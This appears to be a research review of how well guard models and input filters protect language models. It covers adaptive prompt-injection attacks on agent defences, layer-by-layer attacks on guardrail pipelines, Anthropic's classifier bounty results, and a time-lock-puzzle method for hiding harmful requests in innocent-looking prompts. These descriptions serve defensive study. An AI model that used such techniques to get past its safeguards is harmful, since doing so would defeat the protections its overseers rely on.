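With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing anything about MELON, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. Given a full description of the defence, the program quickly learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. Kerckhoffs' principle is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The attacker could evade MELON just by knowing that it compared two runs, without discovering the dummy request that was meant to work like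 a key.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues compared the human attackers with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had tried. The scenarios covered all the defences tested on AgentDojo and several protected models. The program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt the same scenario while the program had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. One beat the program, with a success rate of 75%, and the other two did worse. The researchers think the program would have gained a lot from several independent runs, since its results varied widely.

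The human attackers had less information than the program. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions and whether each attempt had worked, but the organisers didn't tell them the protected model's name or that a defence might be in place. They still produced hundreds of successful injections against the filters.

The competition's success rates per attempt can also be misleading. In the challenge with Llama Prompt Guard 2, 23.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% in the same challenge without the filter. The filter is very unlikely to have made the attack easier. The scoring rewarded short injections, so people who had found one that worked probably raised the rate by submitting many shorter versions of it.

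### Attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against combinations of guardrails, which an operator might try after a single filter fails. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) studied such combinations in more detail.

They built pipelines with one filter checking the input to the protected model, Qwen3-14B, and another checking its replies. They tried six guard models as filters, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They call this rate impractically high for most uses, so the setup favours the defender. However, the set included requests chosen because language models often refuse them by mistake, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

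The main test was ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with weapons. An attack counted as a success only if a language model judge gave the answer top marks for being both specific and convincing. McKenzie and colleagues first used general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the filters. The best of these, which reworded each request persuasively in up to 40 ways, succeeded on 99% of requests with no filter, 84% with Llama Guard 4, 77% with Llama Guard 3 and 13% with ShieldGemma.

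In a static test, the attack never succeeded against Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters that was given instructions and a few examples so that it would act as a filter. ShieldGemma, a version of the same model fine-tuned for filtering, did worse. The static test alone would have made the Gemma 2 pipeline look unbreakable.

McKenzie and colleagues then developed attacks on the layers one by one and combined them. They also built a similar attack on a surrogate pipeline, which used a different model and much simpler instructions, then tried it on the Gemma 2 pipeline.

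| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | What the attacker learns from each query | Success rate | Computing cost of developing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | Whether the whole attempt worked | 0% | Not reported |
| Layer by layer | Which layer blocked it | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| Transferred from the surrogate | Whether the whole attempt worked | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

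Knowing which layer blocked a request helps an attacker, who can then work on getting past the layers one at a time. Suppose there are three layers, and each independently lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about a million attempts to get past all three at once. One who sees which layer blocked each attempt needs only about 300, or about 100 per layer.

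This calculation assumes that the solutions don't interfere with each other when combined. That was only partly true, because the combined attack sometimes made the protected model's answers less helpful or less relevant. The 71% is also the best result from four versions of the attack. The filters still gave some protection, since ordinary rewording had succeeded on 99% of requests without them. The costs exclude the considerable computing time spent trying different settings.

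The transferred attack sent the target at most 40 queries per request, so an operator would have had little chance to notice it. But it relied on two conditions that an outsider might not have. First, McKenzie and colleagues saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual filters to choose the best ones, although they think an outsider could choose them by testing on the whole pipeline. Second, the attack would have failed if an output filter had checked the reply while the model was still writing it.

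### Hiding which layer blocked the request

McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to make all refusals look alike, whether they come from a filter or from the protected model's own training. For example, the protected model could write the refusal even when a filter has blocked the request. Response time can also reveal which layer was responsible for a refusal, so they suggest running every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it.

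This advice is harder to follow with a cascade that sends only uncertain inputs to a slower second filter. An attacker could infer from the extra delay that an input scored between the two thresholds. Sending every input to the second filter would hide this, but would also lose most of the savings that justified the cascade.

To make transfer less likely, the researchers recommend that operators keep their filters and any closely related ones private, and train them on private data or start from an unpublished base model. They do not guarantee that these measures would stop the attack.

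McKenzie and colleagues tested two commercial systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, in which users could tell which layer had blocked a request. Anthropic's interface showed this directly for Claude Opus 4, and users could infer it from how GPT-5 responded. The researchers combined separate weaknesses in the layers and got harmful answers from both systems. On Claude Opus 4, one universal attack worked on 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons.

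The researchers' search program failed against Claude Opus 4's input filter at first, because the filter blocked every attempt and the program had no partial success to improve on. It helped only after people had found a partial bypass by hand. Anthropic had approved the experiments, and the volume of harmful queries would otherwise have led to a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses after the researchers reported them.

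### What can be said for the filters

The search program that defeated the four filters had advantages many attackers lack. It saw confidence scores, which an operator can hide, and it had plenty of computing power and one of the best language models of the time to write its injections. But when it succeeded, it usually needed only a few dozen queries, and the people in the competition succeeded without seeing any scores. Hiding the scores and limiting each user to a few hundred queries would therefore not have been enough to protect these filters.

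Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their static test supports the claim that filters can stop such attacks for PIGuard, which cut the success rate from 30% to 0%, and for Protect AI's detector, which cut it to 15%. The test gives little support for that claim in the case of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which left the rate at 26%, and Model Armor, which left it at 28%.

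A filter also has fewer attacks to stop if the protected model resists most injections by itself. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an adaptive attacker with 25 queries per scenario succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacker had far fewer queries than the 800 Nasr and colleagues allowed.

Some developers have since trained or tested their filters against adaptive attacks. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model for web agents that was trained on attacks that adapted to it as it learned, similar to the approach that worked best on images. The model caught nearly all injections aimed at the guard itself, and its developers also report strong results against a separate adaptive attack program. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that removes injected instructions from a text instead of blocking the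 whole text. Injections that its developers wrote to fool it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the filters' own developers, and earlier developers had also reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks written by hand in advance are also weaker than a search that learns from each failure. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter that cleaned up tool results withstood the first two stages of attack but let a noticeable share of attacks through in the third, when the attacker adapted to that defence.

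Output checks may hold up better than input filters when the operator knows exactly what to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. An input filter's job is harder because the operator can't list every harmful instruction in advance, whereas an output check can look for known secrets.

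## Has any deployed filter held up under sustained attack?

The best evidence that a filter can survive comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. The classifiers also check the model's replies, so they are not strictly input filters.

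### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but not helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The rules about allowed content keep the classifiers from blocking every question related to the subject.

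To turn the rules into training data, the researchers used a language model that had no training to refuse:

1. The model writes questions that cover all the categories in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers augment this data by translating the texts, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.

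They also add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attacks. The method partly resembles adversarial training on images, except that the training attacks come from descriptions of known techniques rather than from a search against the classifier as it learns.

The first version had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt. After every token of the reply, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and stopped it if that score passed a threshold. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it might miss harmful content written in a private code. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

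### The first test

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

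Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five with as much detail as the unprotected model gave. One report had seemed to succeed on all ten because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

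Many single answers did get through. More than 30 reports contained a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest. Attackers mostly did this by rewording a question until it seemed harmless, or by getting very long replies that scored points on the grading rubric. Sharma and colleagues think many of these replies were less useful than their scores suggest.

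They focused on universal jailbreaks because they worried most about non-experts, who would need reliable and detailed answers to a long series of questions. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%.

A defence against prompt injection can't rely on this, because one wrong action by the agent may be enough. In 2025, Anthropic tested injections against agents that operate a computer in about 600 scenarios, and its safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4 from 29% to 11%. Software developer Simon Willison discussed these figures on his blog in May 2025 and considered one success in ten far too many.

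The first test was also weak evidence for a usable filter. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and no company could deploy a filter that refuses so much.

### How much the input classifier did alone

Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from this test and ran them against systems with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
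|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The model's own safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that safety training had missed, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest. The attacks' success rate was low even without protection, probably because many attackers had changed the question's meaning to get it past the classifiers.

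This was a static test of the separate layers. The attackers had written their prompts against the complete system, and some had put effort into disguising the reply, which would be unnecessary against an input filter alone. An attacker who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on it, so the 2% is not a good estimate of how often an adaptive attacker would succeed.

### The public challenge of February 2025

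Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a static test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, it reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration system online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 participants passed at least one question. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

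Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Another was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method to some questions. The other two participants needed more than one method to pass all eight questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

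The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them when someone found a weakness. But a real attacker would have more than a week. The defences had already failed by the sixth day, so a longer challenge would probably have produced more universal jailbreaks.

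### Judging the reply together with the prompt

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the use of separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, where the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The output classifier missed these replies because it hadn't seen the prompt.

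The researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. Reading the two together makes disguised replies easier to recognise. It also helps with scattered requests, because the model often has to put the pieces back together before it can answer.

An input filter can't use that evidence because it runs before the model replies. Some of the improvement in Anthropic's later systems is therefore unavailable to any input-only filter, however well its developers train it.

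### A first stage that escalates

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair, because a larger model now had to process the replies. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a smaller classifier passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one and never refuses any itself.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. Since it had to read everything, it still accounted for 77% of the system's cost. In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model's activations took its place at almost no extra cost. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the logits of both stages:

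final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The researchers tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the system flagged only 0.05%, so it judged more than 99% of the escalated exchanges acceptable. On a service with 10 million requests a day, refusing everything the probe escalated would block 550,000 requests, compared with 5,000 for the full system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

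### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs for maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
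|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

Four of the jailbreaks for the old pair worked on all eight questions and took attackers an average of 27 hours to find. Attackers found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

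The final system clearly saves a lot of computing, but how much it reduces refusals depends on which older version it is compared with. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a small sample of traffic to the 2025 version. The old design in the table refused only 0.073%, because the researchers had rebuilt it and set its thresholds for a low refusal rate. The final system refuses about a third less than that rebuilt version and slightly more than either of the intermediate designs.

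The vulnerability rates are harder to compare, because the last one is based on a single discovery and the tests differed in more than the classifiers. Between the second and third tests, the researchers changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics. The protected model also changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. There is fairly good evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, since both of the next two designs had about half the old pair's rate. There is much less evidence that the final design is more robust than the two before it.

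### What evasion costs the attacker

Even an attacker who gets past the classifiers may end up with a less capable model. In the science test described earlier, Claude Opus 4 kept about 15% of its advantage over random guessing under one jailbreak and about half under the other.

This loss makes the classifiers more useful than a count of successful attacks suggests. A better classifier could also increase the loss by blocking the simpler disguises. But the loss isn't always so large, since AISI's automated attack still led to fairly detailed answers after some further prompting.

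### Attacks from outside the bounty programme

Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the programme missed weaknesses that more skilled attackers could find. The footnote doesn't cover the final system, but that system was tested with only about a third as many queries.

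AISI's attack probably targeted an earlier version too. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues began their trial of the final system four days later, and only as a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real traffic without affecting what users see. Davies and colleagues call their target only "Constitutional Classifiers", and the date alone doesn't show which earlier design that was.

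Their success is therefore not direct evidence that the final system fails. But their search used about 660,000 queries, more than three times the combined total from all attackers in the final system's test, so that test can't show that the system would withstand a similar search. Davies and colleagues expect that improving a classifier that judges each exchange separately could slow their attack but probably wouldn't prevent it.

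AISI says its red team has jailbroken every model it has tested, although some companies' safeguards now take more time and skill to break. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections against the automated attack after AISI told them about it.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used stricter classifiers than for any earlier model, partly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak fools the classifiers only slightly, the attacker gets an answer from within this margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

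A larger margin has much the same effect as a lower threshold, including more false positives. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. To make false positives less disruptive, the system sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them.

Before the release, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, though the company thinks someone probably will eventually. It aims to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to detect successful attacks quickly.

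The statement followed a dispute about a narrower bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until 1 July.

Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same work. It has an interest in that conclusion, but Willison recounts that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on the bypass and says Anthropic did not pay her, also considered it routine defensive work. If they are right, the bypass gave the researchers nothing dangerous. It still shows why filters have difficulty with computer security. Repairing a flaw takes much of the same help as exploiting it, so the classifiers have to block some legitimate work or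 allow some requests that could help an attacker.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a static result for one known technique, and a different approach might still work. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### Later tests and adjustments

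In July, the outside research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and of Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each.

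This is better evidence than a company's test of its own product, and it shows a large difference between deployed systems. The comparison covers each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from filters. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cascade. A fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchanges that do.

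Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. On 7 August, it announced an update that cut the number of biology-related requests Fable 5 passed to a less capable model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company expected users to notice the difference most on everyday health and educational questions. Some of Fable 5's resistance in July may have come from blocking so much, and a test run before the update can't establish whether the looser version is equally robust.

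Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden restriction gives an attacker less to learn from than an open refusal, but honest users can't tell why an answer is poor. The company later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. It warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers.

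Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a check after the reply, in which Claude assesses the safety of the conversation it has just had (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The check comes too late to serve as an input filter, but it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Some of this misuse may have involved subjects that the blocking classifiers don't cover. Even so, red-team results include only the attacks that testers find, and people who misuse a model have no reason to report their successes.

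## Does a filter's small size itself make it weaker?

Small size could weaken a filter in two ways. The filter may be unable to read a disguised request that the protected model can read, or it may be easier to fool with text that it can read. Cryptographers have proved a theorem about the first problem. The evidence on the second comes from experiments on classifiers of many sizes.

### The filtering theorem

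Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no fast input filter can work. The theorem involves two programs that write prompts. G writes innocent prompts, like those of an ordinary user, and has to produce a wide variety of them. G′ belongs to the attacker and runs about as fast as G. For any such G, there exist a G′ and a language model M′ with these properties:

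- Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
- If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts written by G′ from prompts written by G.

A filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless, so Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept nearly all of G's innocent prompts. It must then accept nearly all of the attacker's prompts too. If it blocks 0.1% of the innocent prompts, it also blocks about 0.1% of the attacks.

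### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle delays when a message can be read. The sender can lock the message quickly, but anyone who wants to read it must first do a fixed amount of computation. According to *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026), most designs require the solver to do a sequence of steps that can't run in parallel, so buying more computers doesn't help.

Ball and colleagues use the original design, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner published in 1996. The sender picks two large primes, p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The puzzle consists of n and r, and its solution is

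r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know p and q has to do the t squarings one after another. The sender does know them, and can first compute

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then r^e mod n, which is the same number.

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, and then computes 2⁴ = 16. With numbers this small, the shortcut saves little. But if t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the sender needs a few thousand multiplications and the solver needs a billion.

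Decades of use in cryptography have not produced a faster way to do repeated squaring, but nobody has proved that none exists. A quantum computer could break this design by factoring n. Newer designs rely on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof works with those designs.

### Hiding a request in an ordinary prompt

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random. The computer makes these picks with a string of random bits. G′ supplies a string of its own instead:

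1. It creates a time-lock puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. It joins the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string R, which looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle.
3. It runs G with R in place of the random bits.

The output, which might be a request for a poem, reads like any other prompt from G. M′ recovers R from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the decryption fails, as it almost always does for an innocent prompt, M′ answers the prompt as written.

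Working back to R is difficult because a token alone may not reveal which random bits were used to pick it. For example, if G gives a token a probability of 3/4 and uses two random bits to decide whether to pick it, three of the four possible pairs of bits lead to that token. Ball and colleagues solved this by carrying the leftover randomness into the choice of later tokens, so that the whole prompt determines every bit.

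The attacker doesn't need to query the filter. G′ needs only G, the harmful request and a value of t for which the filter can't find the solution in time. The proof covers every filter that runs in less than the time limit, however its developers trained it, so hiding the scores, closing accounts or retraining after each attack would make no difference. Davies and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of queries because they had to search for a mistake in a particular filter.

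### How much faster the filter has to be

In the formal version, M′ takes roughly t steps per token, and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were 10¹², it would cover filters that take well under a million steps, but not a filter that uses even a thousandth of the model's compute.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which leaves open what filters between t^ε and t can do.

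The steps in solving a time-lock puzzle also have to be done one after another. A filter that reads the prompt in a single pass can do only as many steps in a row as it has layers, usually a few dozen, however many parameters each layer has. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass for every token it writes. Making a filter larger would therefore do little against such a puzzle, but letting it run longer would help.

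### From one contrived model to real ones

The theorem proves only that a model like M′ exists. M′ contains a routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and in the 2025 proof it also checks the decrypted text against a built-in list of harmful requests. No one would build a chatbot this way by accident. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but argue that one such model is enough for their purpose, because they are considering an outside body that must filter a model without seeing its weights. Such a filter would have to work whatever is inside the model.

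That is a good argument against relying on filters for an untrusted model. It is weaker for a company that trained the protected model itself and has no reason to suspect a hidden routine. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Ball and colleagues also consider an attacker who made the model and shares a secret key with it. Under standard assumptions, no practical filter can then detect the hidden requests, even one that uses more computation than the model.

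M′ answers in plain text, so a classifier that checks its replies could still recognise a harmful one. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns replies whose harm is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan with damaging long-term effects.

### Fourteen guard models and prompts that take work to read

Real models have no puzzle-solving routine, but they can decode many disguised prompts given enough time. In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues encoded 1,097 known jailbreaks in five standard ways. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of the originals and 66% to 88% of the encoded versions. ShieldGemma 2B let through 79% of the originals, and encoding raised this to at most 92%.

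Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, tested the idea on four commercial chat services, using only the ordinary chat interface. The protected model had to do a lot of work to read their prompts. They got answers to all 12 forbidden requests on three services and to 11 on the fourth. The companies don't publish how their safeguards work, so we can't tell from these results how much of the failure was due to input filters.

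They therefore tried two types of these prompts on 14 downloadable guard models with 22 million to 671 billion parameters. The table shows five of these models. A model "caught" a type if its average score on that type was at or above the threshold that worked best on a standard benchmark.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average time per prompt | Types of attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 184 million | 6 ms | One |
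| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 47 ms | None |
| YuFeng-XGuard, with written reasoning | 8 billion | 579 ms | None |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | 32 billion | 1,463 ms | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 671 billion | 3,486 ms | Both |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, so the two are the same size. V3 answered almost at once and missed the attacks, while R1 reasoned at length and caught them, so size alone was not enough. A modest amount of reasoning was not enough either, since XGuard wrote 171 tokens on average and still missed both types of attack.

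Fairoze and colleagues put the slowdown from using such a reasoning model at 3 to 70 times. The top of that range fits a comparison with the first Prompt Guard, which took 52 milliseconds. Protect AI's detector took only 5 milliseconds, so R1 was about 700 times slower. R1 wrote about 2,400 tokens per prompt on average, but tens of thousands for prompts that were hard to read. An operator could hardly make every user wait that long.

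The result is weaker than the theorem because a prompt full of encoded text looks encoded, whereas prompts from G′ look exactly like innocent ones. PIGuard gave high scores to one type of attack in 6 milliseconds, surely without decoding anything, and Protect AI's detector gave high scores to the other. A small filter could flag text it can't decode and send it to a slower model, as a cascade does. This would cause some delay for programmers and students, who often send encoded text for harmless reasons.

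Developers can also train a filter to read a particular disguise. Fairoze and colleagues accept this, but point out that there are unlimited disguises and an attacker can switch to another one.

### Classifiers from 8 million to 14 billion parameters

Most attacks on filters use text that the filter can read. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger classifiers resist such attacks better. They made classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). These sizes cover most of the filters that operators use.

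The classifiers learned up to six tasks, including detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and choosing the less harmful of two replies. On spam, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%, so a test on ordinary messages would have shown almost no difference between them.

Howe and colleagues then used a white-box program to add ten tokens to the end of texts each classifier had classified correctly, and measured how often this caused a misclassification. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmful replies, but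 not on spam.

A larger model is not reliably more robust if its developers have done nothing to make it so. Attacking it takes more computation, because the attacker has to run the model at every step. That matters little to someone attacking a filter through its operator's service, because the operator pays for the computation.

### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues next put the classifiers through repeated rounds of adversarial training, mixing attacked texts with ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

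Larger classifiers held up better when the attack changed slightly. The training attacks always put the added tokens at the end of the text. When a new attack put them nine tenths of the way through, the large classifiers kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training didn't reliably protect models of any size. This limited advantage is relevant to filters because an adaptive attacker looks for such changes.

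The study also compared how much computation each side needed. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding on 2% of texts by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, though. If that trend continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but none of the models in the study had reached that point.

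In October 2026, Canale, in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to estimate how the cost of defence grows with size. Canale registered the method before looking at the results, which prevents an analyst from choosing whichever method gives the most striking answer. The analysis covered eight Pythia spam classifiers, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. It measured the computation B needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy, and fitted the formula

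B = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters. The estimate of α was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A classifier ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation to reach the same target. Relative to the computation used to train the original language model, the cost of defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

Canale concludes that scaling helps, which is true relative to model size. But the absolute cost matters more to an operator choosing between two filters, and it was about 33 times higher for the largest model than for the smallest. All the small models also reached the target. On this evidence, small size doesn't prevent a classifier from becoming fairly robust to an attack its developers have trained it against.

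The estimates for three other tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49, although the one for comparing word lengths was too uncertain to classify. The exact figure for spam is also doubtful, because the smallest models had 60 rounds of training, against attacks that grew stronger slowly, while the largest had only five. This probably inflated the compute figures for small models and so made α too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the interval for α from those models alone, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be informative.

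The choice of training attack mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against random added tokens instead of carefully chosen ones, no model of any size reached the 10% target, and the strong attack still succeeded on at least 15% of texts.

### Smaller guard models that beat their larger siblings

Young's comparison of ten guard models included two pairs from the same family, and in both pairs the smaller model was more accurate.

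| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 35.9% | 59.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 48.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 5.7% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 54.7% |

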